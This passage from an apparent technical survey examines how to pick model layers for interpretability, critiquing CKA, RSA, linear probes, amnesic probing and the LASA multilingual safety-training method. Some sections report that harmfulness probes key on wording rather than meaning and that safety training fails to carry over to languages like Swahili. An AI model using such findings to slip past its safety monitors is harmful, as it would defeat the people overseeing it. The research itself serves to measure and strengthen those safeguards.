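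Davari and colleagues showed the reverse, that CKA can change while behaviour stays almost the same. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while moving its CKA map towards a target. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.4% after they raised the similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it between all layers. Networks retrained to produce maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin were 85.5% and 85.3% accurate. In the network they examined, retraining had moved part of one class away from the other images, much as in their theorem.

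These networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never meet such changes. They recommend using several measures and being cautious when a model's origin is unknown. The experiments do show that a layer's CKA score does not determine what later layers do with its activations, which matters when choosing where to intervene.

Irrelevant activity can also hide a perfect match. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks that solve a task differently from a reference network. They decided against penalising CKA or RSA because a network could copy the reference solution in part of its activity and push both scores arbitrarily close to 0 by filling the rest with irrelevant activity. Instead, they penalised how well the new network's activity linearly predicted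 the reference network's.

The same can happen between languages. Suppose English and Swahili share 20 directions of meaning, each with variance 1, and each language also has one private direction with variance 20. Even with unlimited data, CKA is only 20/(20 + 20²) = 0.05, although a linear map could recover all 20 shared directions exactly, so a low CKA is poor evidence against a shared meaning space.

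Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that two networks with identical cores can also score low if one of them rescales or duplicates some of its units. Suppose one network has 20 independent coordinates with equal variance, and a second has the same coordinates but with 100 copies of one of them. The CKA between the two is 0.27, even though the second network can compute the same output by giving each copy a hundredth of the original weight. Yamins and Nayebi propose a canonical version of CKA to correct this. The problem does not arise when comparing two languages at the same layer of one model, because both use the same coordinates.

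### Features that survive translation

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether RSA can give high scores to systems that respond to different features. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, whose position revealed the category. The classifiers trained with the added pixel learned to rely on it, with perfect accuracy when it was present and close to chance accuracy when it was not.

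Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network's activations also had pixels far apart in the image. On test images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was about as high as between two ordinary networks, which they call a mimic effect. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry. On images without the pixel, it was low however the positions were chosen. In a similar experiment, a network that relied entirely on a small patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as an ordinary network did.

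In these experiments the researchers fitted the positions to a known geometry, and such a fit might seem unlikely to arise by accident. To address this objection, in their last study they placed the pixels according to a simple tree of categories, with living things apart from objects, humans apart from animals, and faces apart from bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. Many features of natural images, such as colour and texture, may follow the same tree.

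Dujmović and colleagues do not claim that such a feature explains any particular published result. They object to concluding from a high score between two complex systems that both represent the same features. They defend RSA as a way to test a clearly stated hypothesis when the researcher builds one of the two tables from theory.

Comparing translations can lead to the same mistake, because translated questions share much more than their meaning. Names, digits and question marks often stay the same, and long questions have long translations. Suppose a layer records only length, and three questions have 5, 10 and 20 words in English and 6, 11 and 24 in Swahili. The distances between them are 5, 15 and 10 in English and 5, 18 and 13 in Swahili. The RSA score is 0.99 and CKA is above 0.99, although the layer contains no information about the questions' meaning. Three questions are too few for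 a reliable score, but a longer list would give a similar result if question lengths in the two languages were still closely correlated.

Neither debiasing nor an ordinary shuffle helps here, because both correct only for chance agreement. The agreement in length is real, and shuffling the questions destroys it along with any agreement in meaning. A better baseline swaps questions only with others that have similar length, digits and names.

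High similarity scores in early layers are especially suspect because these layers are closest to the raw input. Davari and colleagues compared a trained image classifier with an untrained one and with one trained on random labels. CKA was high in the early layers, even though the three networks had very different filters and probes showed that their features were not equally useful. A likely explanation is that the early layers of any network preserve some of the similarities among its inputs. Running the translated questions through an untrained copy of the language model would show how much of a score comes from these preserved similarities.

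Topics can also inflate the CKA score. *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues that CKA mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual inputs, and that the categories dominate when the inputs span many of them. A list of questions about cooking, chemistry and football could therefore score highly at a layer that distinguishes the topics but not the questions within them. Subtracting each topic's average within each language before computing CKA removes the topics' contribution.

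Researchers can also control for known surface features by building a table of how much the questions differ in length, digits and shared names, regressing it out of both distance tables, and correlating the residuals. Dujmović and colleagues warn that such corrections may fail when the confounding features are unknown, as they usually are for photographs, though many are easy to list for text.

An even safer test uses questions in which meaning and surface form vary separately. "Did Maria lend Tom 40 dollars?" and "Did Tom lend Maria 40 dollars?" have the same names, digits, length and punctuation but different meanings. A paraphrase such as "Did Tom borrow forty dollars from Maria?" keeps the meaning of the first question but changes the order of the names and the form of the number. If RSA between languages stays high across many such questions, surface features are a much less plausible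 explanation.

### Baselines for a peak across layers

Reporting only the best score from many layers raises the chance score, as it does for silhouettes, and this adds to the bias from width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, generated pairs of artificial models whose layers contained independent random numbers and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. This maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two layers.

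Their correction uses shuffled maxima like those described for silhouettes, here obtained by shuffling the inputs of one model. The researcher takes the 95th percentile of these maxima as a threshold τ and converts the observed maximum T into

T_cal = max((T − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A value of 0 means the peak is no higher than chance could easily produce, and a perfect score is still 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum left some inflation in their tests.

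Gröger and colleagues used the method to test the claim that image models and language models converge on a shared representation as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images and captions. After correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that the models come to agree on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry.

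Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. CKA's chance score depends on effective dimension, so the threshold for a maximum tends to follow the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the best real match lies elsewhere. In the first LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that they could predict from the features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

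The dispute matters for layer selection because a threshold for the maximum tests whether any layer scores above chance, not which layer is best. Suppose layer 10 has a CKA of 0.50 between languages and an effective dimension of 5 on 101 questions, while layer 20 has a CKA of 0.55 and an effective dimension of 45. Their chance scores are 0.05 and 0.45, so layer 20 has the higher raw score but layer 10 is much further above chance. Debiased CKA avoids most of this problem because its chance score is 0 at every layer. A shuffled maximum can then test whether the highest score is above chance.

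Nearest-neighbour overlap is a useful second measure. For each of n questions, the researcher finds the k nearest questions in English and in Swahili and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. The fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at every layer, whatever the width or effective dimension. Overlap is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of the distances, whereas Shi and colleagues show that such a distortion can bring CKA close to 0. But with k fixed, adding questions brings the k nearest ones closer, so the measure tests finer distinctions and the overlap can fall. Scores from question sets of different sizes are therefore easier to compare if k grows in proportion to n.

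## Control experiments on probes

A linear probe can find one informative direction and ignore the rest, so offsets and high-variance directions affect it much less than they affect silhouettes and CKA. The same flexibility makes high accuracy easy to obtain. A high score shows that some classifier can extract the labels from this sample of activations, but the classifier may be fitting noise, memorizing words from its training data, or relying on surface form. Each possibility needs its own control.

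### Fitting random labels

A linear probe for two classes has one weight for each of the layer's d coordinates, plus an offset b. It fits n labelled examples perfectly if it can solve

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. This is a system of n equations in d + 1 unknowns. When n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others), it has a solution for every possible labelling.

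The study of five emotions described earlier had 375 inputs at a width of 3,584, so a linear probe could fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. Adding data reduces this problem slowly. By Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, a linear probe of width d can still fit half of all two-class labellings of 2(d + 1) points, which is 7,170 points in this study.

Training accuracy is therefore worthless as evidence at these sizes. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on 450 prompts and call such scores uninformative. The minimum test is accuracy on held-out inputs, where a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss gets about half right.

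The held-out inputs also have to differ enough from the training inputs. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probed for harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both classes contain alarming words; one safe prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth.

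For each left-out group, Tsatsos also chose a new layer, using only the seven training groups and picking the layer where the difference-of-means direction classified them best. The chosen layer changed with the group left out, ranging from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe's accuracy can come from memorisation even on held-out data, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can succeed by identifying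 the word and recalling its tag.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

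Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network, which applied random weights to ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe gave these results.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are more accurate, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity to guess the tag, and that word identity is easier to read at the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors. Accuracy on the untrained network is within 0.9 points of accuracy on both trained layers, so most of the accuracy does not depend on what those layers learned.

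*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look unlike language, since a word such as "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best model for such a task just memorises the vocabulary. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe looked the least selective when judged by control tasks and the most selective when judged by untrained networks. It questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone, because activations from which word identity is easy to read also contribute.

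Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. On average, AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) was 0.28 higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

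*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference is too strong when the property correlates with particular wording. A harmfulness probe that responds only to the word "bomb" could be highly selective, because it could do well on real labels and no better than chance on random ones.

### How hard the labels are to learn

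Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version that is easiest to compute, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on:

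L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the remaining labels and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels at each of two layers, and at both it eventually gives the right label a probability of 0.95, so that encoding each label takes 0.074 bits. It reaches that probability after 50 examples at layer 10 and after 400 at layer 20. If it does no better than guessing until then, at 1 bit per label, the totals are 50 + 950 × 0.074 = 120 bits at layer 10 and 400 + 600 × 0.074 = 444 bits at layer 20. The final accuracy is the same at both layers, but the labels are much easier to learn at layer 10.

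Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousand bits, real tags | Thousand bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the description length was far greater for the random tags. Accuracy was also too noisy to rank the two layers. The first layer was more accurate with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and the second was more accurate with another (97.48% to 97.38%). Description length clearly separated the two layers with every seed.

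Description length favoured the first layer, while selectivity favoured the second. The two scores can disagree because description length is shorter when the tags are easy to learn by any means, while selectivity is lower when words are easy to recognise. A researcher choosing a layer has to decide which of these matters.

### Phrasing and trigger words

None of these controls shows whether a probe detects meaning or a surface feature that correlates with it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *False Sense of Security*, using probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

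They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had it reword these harmless prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, are typical.

| Prompts | Correct answer | Share the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | 99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced | Harmless | 20.6% |
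| Replaced, then reworded | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe had learned to associate a style of instruction with harm. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Results on unfamiliar datasets were worse still. A probe trained on one set of harmful questions detected 41.7% of AdvBench, and one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, trained on another set, detected 0.4%. The probes had probably learned more than these figures suggest, because each test set contained only one class. A probe that labels nearly all unfamiliar inputs as harmless would fail on every harmful set and do well on a harmless one, and these probes did correctly classify 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar harmless set.

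The rectangle of questions and languages shows how this can happen. A probe trained in English classifies a question as "bicycle" if its horizontal coordinate is above 1.5. If switching to Swahili also moved both questions 2 units to the right, they would lie at 2 and 5, and the probe would classify both as "bicycle". Its accuracy in Swahili would be 50%, but its AUC would be 1 because the bicycle question would still score higher. Tests on a new surface form should therefore include both classes and report AUC as well as accuracy.

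Choosing another layer did not help. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the first, middle and last layers scored 97.9%, 99.6% and 99.5% on familiar data, but caught 23%, 32% and 42% of AdvBench prompts. When asked directly, the model classified 99.8% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. That result does not prove that a better probe would have succeeded on the same activations, because the model may compute something when asked to classify a prompt that it does not compute when it only processes the prompt.

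Tsatsos's results are more encouraging. On XSTest, where alarming words do not reveal whether a prompt is harmful, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On an independent set the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a request calls for and used 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Its probes were 79% accurate on the property the wording was meant to disguise, versus about 62% for stronger text-based classifiers.

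A second language model is a stricter baseline than word counts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model's activations to predict which kind of response it would give, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of up to 0.866. Probes on a 1-billion-parameter model that had only read the same prompts reached 0.72, so much of the signal was in the prompts. Every layer from 4 onwards beat its shuffled-label baseline, so passing that test is almost no help in choosing a layer.

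### Changes of format and language

Probes can exploit input format even more easily than wording. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that probes on Qwen3-14B could perfectly separate types of reasoning task from input format alone. It recommends testing whether a probe can also identify the source dataset, and probing again after regressing out format features. The regression can remove genuine signal if each dataset contains only one type of reasoning.

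Varying meaning and form separately from the start is safer. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is talking to a real user. A probe trained on benchmark-style tests and casual user messages reaches nearly 100% accuracy through format alone. The study therefore added tests in a casual format and user messages in a benchmark format, and trained on all four combinations so that format no longer predicted the label. Leaving one format out of training would be stricter, because the probe could not learn a separate rule for it.

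Balani and Panda did this with languages, training harmfulness probes on English prompts and testing them on translations into nine others. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. The hard condition used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording. Some of the AUC results for Qwen2.5-7B follow.

| Test language | Easy condition | Hard condition |
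|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The hard condition suggests that the model's representation of harmfulness largely carries over to French but not to Amharic, where the probe does little better than chance. The easy condition alone would have suggested that it largely carries over to every language. Poor translation explains at most part of the drop in AUC. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

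The best layer also changed. The English AUC peaked at layer 13 in the easy condition and layer 23 in the hard one. In Aya-Expanse-8B, it peaked at layers 3 and 20. Balani and Panda take this as a sign that meaning requires more computation than surface cues. The peak AUCs are so close to 1 that several layers may be practically tied, so the exact layer numbers deserve little weight. Still, the shift is large enough that a layer chosen from one set of easy contrasts may not be the best for harder ones.

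Even in the hard condition, the probe could succeed by memorising labels. The test prompts were translations of the 450 training prompts, which are few enough for the probe to fit individually. If a layer represents a prompt and its translation similarly, the probe can give the translation the memorised label without detecting harmfulness. Testing on translations of held-out prompts would rule this out. A version of Hewitt and Liang's control would measure the effect of memorisation by training the probe on random labels for the English prompts and checking whether it predicts the same labels from the French translations.

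The strongest evidence that a probe detects meaning independent of form is that it works on new questions in a form it never saw in training, with harmful and harmless examples matched for wording, length and format. The probe should also beat a text-only classifier under the same conditions. This is easy when the training and test languages have different vocabularies, so matching names, digits and punctuation matters more in that case.

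### Information a network does not need

None of these controls shows that a network uses the information, since networks P and Q from the first section would get identical results.

Trained networks can carry readable information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes then read tense from the network's activations for other sentences. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would have been 50% accurate.

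Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but was about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

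### Removing the information

A more direct test of use is to delete the information and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe with weights w and remove its direction from every activation:

h ← h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy when they were visible in the input.

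| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase starts did no damage, although a probe could predict them with 85% accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting any 738 ruins the model. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probing accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they tested, but a sample that small could reveal only a very strong correlation.

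They also removed properties at each layer in turn. When words were masked, as in BERT's training, removing part of speech had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When words were visible, later layers largely recovered part of speech after it was removed from any of the first seven layers, and probes on those later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Unchanged behaviour after a removal can therefore mislead, because the network may have rebuilt the information in later layers.

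The opposite error is also possible. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use correlated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, while the second is positive for instructions and negative for questions. Suppose also that the later layers use only the second coordinate.

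| Request | Activation | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful question | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Harmless question | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless instruction | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone separates harmful from harmless requests, and the closest points lie 1 unit from the boundary. A probe along the diagonal (1, 1) also separates them, with a distance of 1.41, so a method that maximises this margin selects the diagonal. Removing the diagonal direction sets the second coordinate to 0 for two of the four requests, and the later layers can no longer tell whether those two are instructions or questions. Behaviour changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses harmfulness. Harmfulness is still readable for the other two requests.

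Kumar and colleagues also found that removing a property can harm a trained classifier that doesn't use it. They built such classifiers, for example by training on sentence pairs that all had the same value of the property, and then applied Elazar and colleagues' removal method. On data where the property was correlated with the task, one classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance and two others' fell below 60%, which could be mistaken for evidence that they used the property. Comparing against the removal of random directions doesn't prevent this mistake, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated features.

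*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses other removal methods, including LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves no linear probe better than a constant guess. LEACE therefore disturbs other information less than deleting hundreds of directions does. But if harmful requests in the sample are instructions more often than harmless ones are, LEACE must also erase this average difference in format, since a linear probe could otherwise use it. The better remedy is to balance the sample so that harmful and harmless requests have the same mix of formats.

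A well-controlled removal test can give some evidence that a network uses a property at a layer. Steering requires more evidence, because removing a direction tests whether the network needs it, while steering depends on how later layers respond when the activation along that direction is larger than usual.

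## Layer profiles in multilingual models

Translating a question changes its surface form but keeps its meaning, so multilingual models are a natural place to look for layers that organise inputs by meaning. Several kinds of evidence suggest that these layers are in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues built on this pattern in LASA (language-agnostic semantic alignment), which picks one layer by silhouette score and uses it in safety training. The training works well, but their experiments do not show whether choosing by silhouette score gives a better layer than taking the middle one.

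### The silhouette rule

LASA addresses the failure of safety training to carry over to languages it didn't cover. Yang and colleagues used six established methods to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, the model then gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of the English requests but 44% to 57% of the Swahili ones. Yang and colleagues suspected that the model represented the meaning of the Swahili requests well enough, but that ordinary training had tied refusal to the languages it covered. They therefore looked for a layer whose representations depend more on meaning than on language.

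With S for the average silhouette, they choose

L = the layer l that maximises S_question(l) − S_language(l)

and call it the semantic bottleneck. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the silhouette by question follows an inverted U, rising towards the middle layers and falling again, while the silhouette by language follows a U. The difference peaks at layer 14 of 32. The t-SNE plots agree, though such plots cannot show how strongly the activations cluster. In seven models, the rule chose layers between 43.8% and 67.9% of the way through.

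| Model | Layers | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

The two curves largely show the same finding. The distance between translations is *a* in the silhouette by question, and it also enters *b* in the silhouette by language. When translations move closer together, the silhouette by question rises and the silhouette by language falls. The rectangle of two questions in two languages shows this if the questions stay 3 units apart and only the distance between the languages changes.

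| Distance between languages | By question | By language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.19 | 0.53 | −0.72 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.07 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.31 | 0.98 |

A network in which this distance shrank from 6 to 1 and grew back to 6 would produce both curves, even if the trace of the question never changed. The curves therefore fit two explanations equally well: middle layers build up meaning, or the difference between languages shrinks and returns. The location of the peak can also depend on which languages and questions are in the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that very uniform data may make the bottleneck harder to identify.

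### What LASA does with the layer

After choosing the layer, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small classifier on the layer's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tune the whole model to answer given the classifier's verdict. If the classifier flags a request, the system inserts a short English note before the answer, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language.

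LASA therefore only reads from the chosen layer. It adds nothing to the activations there, and the verdict returns to the model as ordinary text, which passes through every layer, starting with the first. The results can show that harmfulness is readable across languages at the chosen layer, but not what would happen if someone steered the model there.

Yang and colleagues tested the models in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Only the first three appeared in the safety training. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. The best baseline is the established method with the lowest average rate across the ten languages.

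| Model and languages | No extra training | Best baseline | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all ten | 24.7% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 52.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 52.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all ten | 18.8% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 71.0% | 50.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 39.5% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Most of the fall from 24.7% to 2.8% does not depend on the chosen layer, since the best baseline reaches 4.4% without a classifier. Swahili accounts for 10 of the 16 percentage points that LASA gains over that baseline in the Llama model, summed across all ten languages. In the Qwen model, the drop from 50.5% to 19% in a language absent from the safety training is impressive.

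GPT-4o judged the answers. A manual check of 200 verdicts found 96.5% correct overall but only 80% correct in Swahili. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the Qwen result, but they make the smaller Swahili gain in Llama less certain.

The gains held across different fine-tuning methods and translators. Two alternative fine-tuning methods gave average attack success rates of 4.0% and 2.9% in the Llama model. On MultiJail, the rates were 1.7% with training data translated by GPT-4o, 1.4% with NLLB and 1.9% with Google Translate.

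The classifier can only detect meaning that the model represents. Across the Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy on Swahili requests rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili and then levelled off. On requests written in emoji, LASA cut attack success from 29% to 3% when the symbols closely matched the original words. When the model had to infer the meaning, LASA cut the rate from 33% to 11%, while one of the baselines reached 4%. A layer that groups translations of explicit questions may still poorly represent a meaning that takes several steps to infer.

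### The missing comparison with depth

To test the choice of layer, Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the classifier at four other layers, two near the input and two near the output. The chosen layer gave the lowest attack success rate, and the rate rose towards either end of the network. It reached 8.0% at the final layer, so a badly placed classifier can do worse than the best baseline, which has no classifier and a rate of 4.4%.

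This is good evidence that the middle of the network is a better reading site than the ends, but not that the silhouette rule works, because a depth baseline would also have avoided the ends. The ablation did not include the model's middle layer, layer 16, which is two layers after the one the rule chose.

Models in which the rule chose a layer further from the middle would give a better test. In Qwen2.5-7B the rule chose layer 19 and the middle layer is 14, and in Qwen3-32B it chose layer 42 and the middle layer is 32. A baseline could also use the average depth of the seven chosen layers, 57.7%, which gives layer 37 in Qwen2.5-32B, eight layers after the rule's choice. Training LASA at both the baseline layer and the rule's layer in each of these models would show whether the silhouette improves on choosing by depth alone.

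A more direct way to choose a reading site would be to train the small classifier on English, Chinese and Korean at every layer and test it on a fourth language, using the controls already described for probes. This requires no fine-tuning of the large model.

### Shared meaning without dominance

Other studies support the broader claim that languages share a representation of meaning in the middle layers. Many begin with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to show which token the model would predict from it. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Llama-2 with prompts such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, and found that intermediate activations were close to English tokens. The paper favours the explanation that the model works in a space of concepts that lies closer to English words, rather than first translating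 the input into English.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this idea to code, arithmetic, images and sound. They propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, works there, and then converts the result into the form the output needs. For languages, their test is whether

sim(English sentence, its Chinese translation) > sim(English sentence, another Chinese sentence)

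where sim is the cosine similarity of two activations at the same layer. On 5,260 sentence pairs, translations were more alike than unrelated sentences in four models, and the margin was largest in the middle layers.

Both sides of this inequality compare an English sentence with a Chinese one, so a difference between the languages affects both about equally. LASA's rule is stricter because it also compares translations with different questions in the same language. The original rectangle passes Wu and colleagues' test because the English bread question is 4 units from its Swahili translation and 5 from the Swahili bicycle question. It fails LASA's because the English bread question is closer to the English bicycle question, at 3 units, than to its own translation. The semantic hub results therefore support the claim that languages share representations of meaning, but not that meaning dominates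 language in those representations.

The shared space can be closest to English, to another language, or to no language in particular. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens favoured the English word over the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, but its representations of translated text were still most alike there. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise found shared representations without a dominant language in models trained on different mixtures of languages.

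Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects behaviour. They subtracted an intermediate activation for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the resulting steering vector while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This English vector changed the sentiment about as well as a vector built from Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency. The result is evidence of control across languages, which similarity scores cannot provide. The experiment compared languages rather than layers, so it does not identify the best layer.

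### Patching concepts and languages separately

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept independently of language. They gave the model one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, then copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the same position and layer of the lemon prompt.

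| Layer of the patch | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

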